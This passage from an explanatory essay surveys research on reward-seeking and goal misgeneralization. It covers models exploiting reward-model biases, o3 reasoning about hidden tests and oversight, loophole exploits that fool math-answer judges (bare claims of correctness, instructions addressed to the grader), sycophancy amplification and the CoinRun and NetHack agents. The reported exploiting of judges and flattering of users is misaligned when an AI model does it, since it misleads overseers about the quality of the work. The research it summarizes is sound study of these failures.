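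Evidence from inside the network partly supports this. Researchers found an internal feature that represents reward-model biases, and it was active in all 100 short conversations tested. Suppressing the features related to these biases cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 percent. These features also had some effect on the chocolate bias, but most of the effect came from pathways that responded directly to recipes. The model had practised this bias, and training had apparently built an ordinary habit alongside the general aim.

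The replication used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was the one that exploited more biases. Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of training and found that the trained model exploited those more often too. Fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers made the model exploit the five less often, possibly because the training data was imperfectly filtered.

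They also tested biases that the model first encountered in a news article in its prompt. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to follow a preference attributed to a reward model than one attributed to another source, such as an academic reviewer, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For a version built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. How far the aim extends to new biases evidently depends on the model or the training method.

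So a language model can still aim to please judges in cases that its training never rewarded. But the researchers supplied much of what ordinary training would have to produce on its own. The documents gave the model a list of blind spots that an ordinary policy would have to find for itself. In the replication, most of the candidate training answers came from a model whose prompt told it to maximize the reward model's score. The researchers also wrote the opening of that model's private reasoning, which included a plan to exploit the biases.

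In the replication, a language-model classifier scored each answer by counting how many reward-model biases the answer exploited. No reward model with those biases was involved. One could therefore say that the model internalized its real judge's criteria, since the classifier was instructed to reward exploiting those biases.

### What the policy has to know

A policy can aim at approval only if it can represent the judge and has some information about what the judge accepts. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a similar point about schemers, which must understand their situation and pursue some goal coherently. It treats these as extra assumptions that make scheming a rather specific explanation of good performance. Approval-seeking requires fewer assumptions because the policy needs no long-term ambition, but the policy must still know something about its situation.

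Recent language models meet these conditions at least some of the time. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, follows the company's o3 model through a part of its training that preceded any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about hidden tests, oversight and what each task rewarded. On one task this happened even though its reasoning did not get longer overall. OpenAI calls such reasoning "convergently useful", so it should tend to emerge in other training runs.

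A model can think about its judge without exploiting it. Over the same stretch of training, the researchers observed a very low rate of successful reward hacking. A model can also be wrong about its judge, for instance by recognizing a safety test but concluding that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. Stronger evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who changed what o3 believed about its judge and found that the model's behaviour often changed to match, especially late in training.

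They also warn against treating reward-seeking as a property of a whole model. The same policy might reason about its judge on programming tasks, where tests and scores are familiar, but in ordinary conversation rely on simple habits of pleasing people.

### A controller that never sees the judge

Now suppose the table-clearing robot's policy is a small network that turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands. It has never trained on text about automated grading, and it receives neither the judge's prompt nor the reward. By Højmark and colleagues' definition, it can't be a reward-seeker, because it has no beliefs about a judge to guide its behaviour.

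A defender of the pessimistic view can reply that a policy may track the verdict without any concept of a judge. Redwood Research similarly says that a pattern that seeks return only has to behave as though it wanted return, and that most of the reasoning about how to get it can be "cached". In the robot's case, training in effect did the reasoning beforehand by reinforcing movements that get objects out of the picture.

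Some training methods do explicitly predict the reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is common in robotics, usually trains a second network, the critic, alongside the controller to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic has to track the judge's verdict to do this well, but the robot can run without it after training. If the two networks share layers, the controller may keep some features that were useful for predicting the verdict. Even then, the controller can't detect that the judge has changed.

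This reply keeps the prediction that the controller will exploit blind spots but gives up the claim that it aims at approval. How far the exploitation extends depends on what varied in training. If the camera never moved, the controller has learned about one patch of the room, and it will keep pushing plates onto the shelf even after someone turns the camera towards the shelf. If developers moved the camera between attempts and the controller could see where it pointed, the controller could learn to put things outside the camera's view, wherever that was. It would then look like an approval-seeker when the camera moved, but telling it about a new rule in the judge's prompt would not change its behavior.

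## The case that the policy is a bundle of heuristics

A controller that doesn't know a judge exists and pushes plates out of the image is easy to describe without mentioning goals. Training strengthened those of its habits that scored well. On the heuristic view, the same description fits much more capable policies. Their habits may be elaborate, and some may even involve planning, but no single goal explains them all.

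### What reward does to an agent

Alex Turner gives the best-known argument for part of this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine that lifts a slice to the mouth, none of which is about reward. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A person would most directly come to care about reward by already thinking about it when it arrives, so that this thought is strengthened too.

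Turner's artificial example is an agent whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen routines for recognizing trash and picking it up. If the agent later learns that the button changes it, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its training never strengthened thoughts about the button. An agent that cares about trash would also foresee that pressing the button could turn it into an agent that presses buttons instead of picking up trash.

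Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

Under one definition, a reward optimizer is an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A policy that exploits a judge's blind spot isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, because the exploit may itself be a habit.

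Turner argues, against the objection that training selects for policies that get reward, that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that pursue this above all else.

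The red-object example assumes that reward and success always coincide, which isn't true when the judge has blind spots. In comments under the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Lukas Finnveden argue, as the pessimistic view does, that a policy aiming at reward can then outscore one aiming at the task. Steven Byrnes replies that a slightly higher score may not determine which policy training produces, since other parts of the training method can favour the lower-scoring one. A defender of the heuristic view could add that a policy can earn the extra reward by learning one habit at a time, without any general aim of pleasing the judge.

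### Shards and what they predict

Turner and Quintin Pope developed a broader theory of how reward shapes values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes their view that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this builds an influence that favours friendship in similar situations. The introduction to a 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP raises the question of whether advanced AI will ruthlessly optimize one thing or be "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

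A shard can direct planning, so an agent made of shards may want things, but what it wants depends on the situation. A bundle of heuristics can also contain simpler habits that involve no wanting.

Christiano doubts that humans are good evidence here, because human brains do much more than search for a policy that gets reward. The heuristic view therefore needs predictions that researchers can test on artificial agents.

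The heuristics view predicts, for instance, that competence will depend on familiar cues. Suppose the table-clearing robot's judge can detect breakages, and the robot has learned to grip gently whenever it sees a white plate. If this is only a habit, the robot may crush a blue glass bowl. A robot that aims to avoid breaking dishes should grip both gently, provided it can tell that the bowl is fragile.

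A bundle should also make inconsistent trade-offs. The robot might spend a minute protecting a plate in the kitchen but only five seconds protecting the same plate in the dining room, even though the criteria don't distinguish between the rooms. A policy with a single goal should trade time for plates at about the same rate in both.

Finally, learned exploits shouldn't carry over to new flaws in the judge. Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers because the judge overrates length, and developers then replace that judge with one that ignores length but accepts any claim laid out in a table. A policy that has only a habit of padding will keep doing it even if someone tells it about the tables, whereas an approval-seeking policy that believed the message would start making tables.

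### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard experiment on an agent with a body. The experiment used CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. The game itself supplied this reward, so no judge's blind spot could affect it.

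They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always placing the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

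An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a script that only moved or jumped to the right. The researchers, who were promoting their company's training method, think the agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one recording it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found slightly more sensitivity to the coin in their agent, which missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

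This result counts against both other accounts of what a policy learns in training. Collecting the coin was the whole task and the only source of reward. A policy that had internalized the task's criterion as a goal would have gone back for the coin, and so would a policy that pursued reward and had learned that the coin produced it.

### A wrong goal or no goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent as having learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". On this reading, the agent has a goal, but not the intended one.

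Further tests by Langosco and colleagues make that reading harder to accept. They built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the end should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the tested agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

They also examined the critic from the PPO training. Across 950 images, it predicted much more future reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing the coin made no discernible difference. An agent that was seeking reward but was mistaken about where to find it should have stayed by the wall, where the critic predicted the most reward, but this agent didn't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the network that chooses actions doesn't use the critic's estimates, although the two share their image-processing layers.

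The agent may not have registered the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes helper policies trained to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. A helper that saw the screen handed control to the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another helper, which saw only the agent's internal representation from the network's second-to-last layer, did so 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, and tended to do so near ledges. The researchers conclude that the representation does not capture the coin, which would mean the agent had no goal about coins. The evidence is indirect, since an earlier layer might register the coin, or the helper might have failed to use information that was there.

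Trinh and colleagues also had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which move to make. It asked most often at the far right wall, and rarely when it met the coin along the way. They suggest that it may have realized there was no coin at the wall. A simpler explanation is that the level ended there in training, so the agent had learned nothing about what to do next.

"Move right" could still count as a very simple goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a "device" following a fixed rule. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed when it went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when it wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point.

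However, the researchers generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained networks, and their devices could detect only the type of square directly ahead. A habit such as "head for the upper right corner" needs more information than that, so the test would count it as goal-directed. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and they didn't apply it to CoinRun.

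Another of their games shows a habit more clearly. The agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests in the test, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

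Researchers can read a policy's habits directly if the policy is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy, a set of explicit if-then tests, trained to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The tree solved its training layout, but reading it showed that it had not captured the task, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, it is closer to a capability failure, because a stuck agent isn't competently pursuing any goal.

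### Consistent choices without a single goal

More recent work complicates the idea that habits should produce inconsistent choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects placed in mazes. The training reward did not determine how to choose between most of these objects.

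They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

If this formula fits, one number per object accounts for all the agent's choices, so its preferences are consistent in a fairly strong sense. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They predicted 89.73 percent of these correctly.

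The agents clearly weren't choosing at random, but a few simple attractions added together would produce equally consistent choices. Suppose being a cross adds 2 to an object's score, being red adds 1, and being a ring or being black adds nothing. A red cross then scores 3, a black cross 2, a red ring 1 and a black ring 0. An agent with these attractions would rank all four consistently without representing any overall goal.

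Brown and Young found that object features and training history explained much of the pattern in the agents' preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. If both training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change its final preferences significantly. All the tests used the same kind of maze, so they don't show whether an agent would make the same trade-offs in a very different setting.

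The feature an agent follows also varies between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

### Broader training

Most of these agents trained in narrow environments, where crude habits worked well. More varied training can make a general strategy easier to learn than a long list of habits. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins placed anywhere.

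The variety has to include situations where the habit and the intended goal lead to different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training only gets within 0.001 of the best possible average score, it may never correct the habit.

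They propose repeatedly training the policy on mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that an idealized version of this method prevents the failure. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though not in every case. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes, which may not be true of a language-model judge. If the judge accepts a visit to the empty corner, the measured shortfall is zero and the method gives that maze no priority.

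Even when broad training produces a general strategy, that strategy need not be reward-seeking. Turner accepts that many different tasks might together strengthen thoughts about reward, as in the toy model of reward-seeking, but notes that the same training selects equally strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Training would favor reward-seeking agents if the judge had a blind spot that the policy could exploit.

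### Policies that can reason

A large language model can read a task, infer that something will grade the answer, and work out what the grader is likely to accept, so it doesn't have to acquire a general strategy one rewarded action at a time. Turner's 2022 essay contains little analysis of pretrained language models. He has since said that he considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, partly because these models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

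The heuristic view predicts that a policy won't exploit biases that training never rewarded. The model that Marks and colleagues taught about judges' biases did exploit such biases, although it had been given a list of them in advance.

Defenders of the heuristic view can reply that reasoning about the grader may itself be a habit that only some contexts trigger. Højmark and colleagues similarly warn against treating reward-seeking as a property of a whole model. The disagreement is then about how many contexts trigger the habit. If a policy reasons this way in nearly every context and acts on the result, calling it a bundle of heuristics no longer helps much in predicting what it will do.

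Mallen's follow-up to the behavioral selection model explains why it matters whether a policy is a kludge of narrower motives or a coherent reward-seeker, even if both score the same in training. A kludge might hard-code answers to software tests and flatter users because each behavior was rewarded, and a coherent reward-seeker would do the same. When a new and more drastic way of getting reward appears, a capable reward-seeker has a reason to use it, but a kludge fitted to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue a strategy so different from those it learned.

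Mallen also cautions that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which he thinks might be the main influence on an AI's motives. A policy that begins as a bundle of heuristics could notice that they conflict and settle on one aim, and its training scores alone would not show which aim.

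## Which behaviours training against a judge strengthens

The three views differ on whether a policy has to look for its judge's blind spots or can find them by accident. This matters because if only a policy that was trying to please its judge could find them, every exploit would be evidence of that aim. The mathematics of training suggests that a policy can find them by accident, and one group of researchers predicted, before training began, which exploit a policy would find first this way.

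### The best policy under a penalty for drifting

Developers who penalize drift from the original model usually measure it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original policy gives output y to some question, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy does. The divergence, summed over all possible outputs, is:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero if training changed nothing, and large if the trained policy mostly produces outputs that used to be rare. If r(y) is the reward for output y, training tries to maximize:

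Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the original unless drifting earns considerably more reward. When β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this failure distribution collapse.

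*On-Policy Self-Distillation*, a paper about a different training method, includes a short derivation (2026) of the best policy for any β above zero. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every output, this rearranges to log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials gives:

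π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the same formula differently and also shows that no other policy does as well.

Like a single training update, the formula does not depend on why the policy produced an output. An output that the original policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however highly the judge would have scored it. Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of frequencies they had under the original policy.

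### When success and a convincing failure both grow

Suppose a policy succeeds at a task in 20 percent of its attempts, and the judge scores every success 0.9. Another 15 percent are failures that look convincing, which the judge scores 0.8. The other 65 percent are obvious failures and score 0.2.

With β = 0.5, exp(reward/β) is about 6.05 for a success, 4.95 for a convincing failure and 1.49 for an obvious one. Multiplying these by the starting shares gives 1.21, 0.74 and 0.97, which add up to 2.92. Dividing each by that total gives the new shares. The table also shows the results for β = 0.05 and for a judge that swaps the scores for a success and a convincing failure.

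| Outcome | Start | Success scores 0.9, β = 0.5 | Success scores 0.9, β = 0.05 | Success scores 0.8, β = 0.5 | Success scores 0.8, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 41% | 91% | 35% | 15% |
| Convincing failure | 15% | 25% | 9% | 32% | 85% |
| Obvious failure | 65% | 33% | 0% | 34% | 0% |

At β = 0.5, convincing failures become more common under both judges, even though one judge correctly scores success higher. They replace obvious failures because they score far above the policy's average, which starts at 0.43. The success rate doubles under the better judge, so a developer who looked only at that rate would think training was going well.

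At β = 0.05 the order of the top two scores matters much more. Under the better judge, success displaces the convincing failure. With the scores swapped, success rises to about 42 percent as β falls to about 0.21, then declines until it is rarer than before training. A difference of 0.1 in the judge's scores can therefore determine whether stronger optimization makes success more or less common.

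The penalty keeps the policy from succeeding every time. At β = 0.5, a policy that always succeeded would earn a reward of 0.9 under the better judge but incur a penalty of 0.80, because the untrained policy rarely succeeds. Its net reward would be about 0.10, less than the 0.43 that the untrained policy gets with no penalty.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three outcomes for robots that open drawers and stack cubes. It adds that an outcome becomes more common only if it scores higher than the outcomes the policy could produce instead. If a policy could realistically choose only between a success and a convincing failure, the convincing failure would become more common only if it outscored success, whether or not it beat the average over all attempts.

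### Averages and rare high scores

Different instances of the same behaviour usually get different scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the effect of this variation on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can have more effect than the average.

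For example, suppose half of a policy's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 0.5. Most agreeing answers score 0.3, but one in twenty is so charming that it scores 1, so agreeing answers average only 0.335. At β = 0.5, agreement falls from 50 to about 44 percent. At β = 0.05, it rises above 99.9 percent, and almost all the agreeing answers are charming ones. An audit that compared average scores would have wrongly predicted a fall at β = 0.05 too.

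Shapira and colleagues also show that the change shrinks when the original policy already behaves one way almost all the time. If a model almost never agrees with false claims, for example, training has little of that behaviour to amplify. In their experiments, the gap in reward predicted which way behaviour drifted, though they tested this by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning.

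### Training without the penalty

The formula describes an ideal policy that can assign any probabilities to its outputs, independently for each question. A real network shares its parameters across questions and may not be able to match those probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, training tends to settle on a few accepted outputs, because a network can learn to repeat one output much more easily than it can reproduce the ideal mixture. The 91 and 9 percent in the table are therefore a limit that real training may not reach. The trained policy might instead repeat a single kind of success or a single exploit.

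Many developers also leave the penalty out. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), this often makes little difference if they stop training once the policy has drifted a certain distance. The amount of training then limits the drift, much as β would.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO without a penalty to natural selection. GRPO rates each answer against its group's average. In the simplest equation for natural selection, each kind of answer has a fixed score, and its share after time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(score × t). This is the KL formula with time in place of 1/β.

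GRPO itself puts rare behaviours at a greater disadvantage. In Rad and colleagues' equation for two kinds of answer, the share of a rare kind grows at a rate proportional to the square of that share. A kind that starts half as common therefore takes about twice as long to begin growing quickly, and one that starts at zero never grows.

Their analysis also supports the earlier argument that a judge's scattered errors slow training without reversing it. Wrong answers die out whenever the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues added artificial noise to the rewards of a small model learning to program, and found that training reversed at the point where the two shares were equal, as predicted. Blind spots remain an exception, because the analysis assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

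### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied real blind spots in judges. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and its only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with a reference. Judges of this kind sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as stray punctuation, a bare assertion of correctness, an instruction addressed to the grader, or an opening phrase that introduces reasoning, with none following. The researchers examined 14 families of these patterns.

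GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated each pattern's "exposure" by multiplying how often the policy produced it before training against the judge (its "propensity") by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure multiplied by 256, the number of answers in each training step, gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

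In one run, the policy claimed special expertise in place of a solution in 2.13 percent of its answers. The judge accepted this claim on 61 percent of problems, which gives about 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The policy asserted that its answer was provable, without proving it, in only 0.59 percent of answers. The judge accepted this assertion on 90 percent of problems, which gives about 1.4 rewarded answers per step. The policy exploited the claim of expertise first, although the judge was more lenient towards the assertion of provability.

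Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 sampled answers contained any of these patterns, far too few for exploitation to start. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent per pattern. They gave each pattern a different rate in each of three starting policies, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

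The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges. Four judges each trained policies from all three starting points on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs. Three judges held back to test the method added nine runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls with nothing planted. Every run lasted 300 steps with no KL penalty. A hidden checker identified which answers were actually correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

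Policies exploited their judges in 12 of the 36 runs. Lyu and colleagues then did ten more runs and recorded their predictions in advance. In four of these, a rule rejected one of the planted patterns, as if a developer had patched it. The other six started from policies with two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure ranked them differently from the false-positive rate or from propensity. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first.

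| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | False-positive rate alone | Propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern that the policy exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before that point, as expected if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before the policy exploits it. The patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began. The squared growth in the equation for GRPO also implies such a delay, although that equation treats each question separately.

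### Hard problems and accurate judges

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main experiment happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with much higher exposure did not lead to exploitation.

GRPO explains part of this. The usual version subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a rare reward counts for more. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, and about 0.35 if seven are. The vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of the policy's early answers on hard problems and almost two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems.

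Exploits also had less to beat. A pattern that the judge accepts 61 percent of the time does far better than the policy's typical attempt at a hard problem, and no better than its typical attempt at an easy one. A correct answer would score higher still, but the policy could rarely find one, whereas the same phrase could pass on many different problems. (The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.)

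The judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 97.9 percent on the policy's ordinary answers. It scored about 0.96 out of 1 on the measure Rad and colleagues use, well inside the range where noise should only slow learning, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Only one of the same three starting policies exploited a less accurate judge, which scored 93.3 percent. The more accurate judge accepted two of the planted patterns on more than 60 percent of problems. The accuracy test didn't reveal this weakness because ordinary wrong answers almost never look like those patterns.

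Some judges were much harder to fool. Policies never exploited xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent of problems. Essentially only one pattern fooled the newest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but policies that had learned that pattern often enough still found the weakness.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict everything that happens during training. In six runs, a second pattern increased sharply after the first had, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

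Early in training, a pattern competes with the policy's ordinary attempts at the problem. Once an exploit makes up most of each group, the group's average rises towards the exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. In one pair of runs, the judge accepted the first exploit on 69 percent of problems and its rival on 86 percent. The rival began to spread rapidly 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other, and had replaced the first exploit by the end of both. This can happen only if the policy still occasionally produces the rival. In the run where the claim of expertise became dominant, the assertion that the judge accepted more often had disappeared from the policy's answers and never came back.

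A run's first exploit can depend heavily on what the policy already tended to do, while longer training favours the behaviour the judge scores highest among those the policy still produces. A policy searching for the highest-scoring answer would also move from lower-scoring exploits to higher-scoring ones, so this change alone doesn't show whether the policy is searching.

### How far the experiment reaches

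Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on one type of problem, and looked only for patterns that other researchers had already described. The 33 main runs with planted patterns share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. The planted material was also a large share of the fine-tuning data in the main experiment, at about a quarter of the examples, compared with 3 to 3.8 percent in the six later runs. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which about 1 percent of reward hacking in the fine-tuning data was enough for the behaviour to resurface in reinforcement learning.

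All three runs with planted patterns showed exploitation, while none of the three matching controls without them did. This supports the claim that propensity matters. But the experiment doesn't show these exploits arising spontaneously, and a policy this small might never have found them in 300 steps. Patterns planted at higher rates increased sharply more often, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance.

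### Exploits without a model of the judge

Even so, the experiment removes one argument that policies aim at approval, which is that a policy could hardly find its judge's blind spots without looking for them. Two numbers were enough to predict the first exploit in nearly every run, and neither measures what the policy believes. The researchers chose the planting rates without regard to what each judge would accept, and GRPO then reinforced the planted behaviours that the judge accepted.

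The content of an exploit is also weak evidence of a policy's goals. Some of the planted patterns address the grader directly or claim its authority. The policy learned these patterns by imitation, and training kept them because they scored well, so transcripts from after training can look like attempts to manipulate the judge without showing that the policy had that aim.

The results do not clearly count against approval-seeking. In half of the 12 main runs, the policy started with a pattern other than the one the judge accepted most often, which an approval-seeking policy that knew its judge well would not have done. But an approval-seeking policy that had to learn from its own rewards would also learn first about the patterns it produced most. Lyu and colleagues also did not tell a trained policy that its judge had changed, which might have shown whether the policy was seeking approval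 or acting from habit.

The results are even weaker evidence about a larger policy after long training. Exposure is how often a policy produces an exploit, whatever the cause. In the small model, the cause was imitation. A model that reasons before it answers could work out what its grader is likely to miss, and the resulting exploits would count towards its propensity in the same way. This matters for policies like OpenAI's o3, which reasoned more and more about what each task rewarded as its training went on.

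The KL formula shows how such reasoning could spread. Suppose that of the 15 percent of convincing failures in the earlier example, 14 points come from habit and 1 point comes from attempts in which the policy reasons about the judge. If both kinds score 0.8, their ratio stays at 14 to 1 however strong the optimization is. If reasoning about the judge instead raises the score to 0.95, the ratio changes only slightly at β = 0.5, to about 14 to 1.3. At β = 0.05 it becomes 14 to 20, so most of the policy's convincing failures now involve reasoning about the judge.

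## What game-playing agents learned from language-model feedback

The exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiment were phrases that a policy could produce in a single answer, but a game-playing agent has to reach an exploit through its actions, sometimes over thousands of moves. In NetHack, every game has a newly generated dungeon, and the player has to explore, fight and find food to stay alive. The agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on NetHack in 2023 are the best-known case of a game agent learning from a language model's judgment, partly because one of them found a bizarre way to complete its task.

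### From preferences to a reward

The researchers first trained a standard NetHack agent on the game's score and recorded its play at regular stages. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens from the recordings and had Llama 2 compare the messages on them. The instructions told Llama 2 to act as an honest judge of good play and progress, and to prefer agents that maximize the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. Before choosing, it had to summarize its knowledge of NetHack and analyse both messages.

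The small reward network then learned to reproduce these choices, using the same formula that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' preferences. When Llama 2 declined to choose, training pulled the values of the two messages together. The new agent got no reward for messages with values in the lower half of the scale. For the others, the reward was the message's value divided by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game, so a second appearance gave an eighth as much reward as the first.

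The new agent was also a small network trained with PPO. Its inputs were the map around it, the current message and statistics such as its health.

### Higher scores and spared pets

An agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's preferences made learning easier by rewarding promising steps early. For example, Llama 2 rated "The door opens" highly because doors lead to new rooms. An agent trained only on the score has to learn this by playing.

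The score-trained agent hurried deeper into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. The Llama 2 agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which the researchers consider closer to how people play.

The researchers also measured how often the agents killed their pets. Every player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the player's score in two ways: the kill earns points, and the pet can no longer kill monsters that the player could have earned points for. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4 percent of the time. The Llama 2 agent killed its pet 33.4 percent of the time, with a spread of about 25 percentage points, and the researchers take the lower rate as a sign that the reward captured human intuition.

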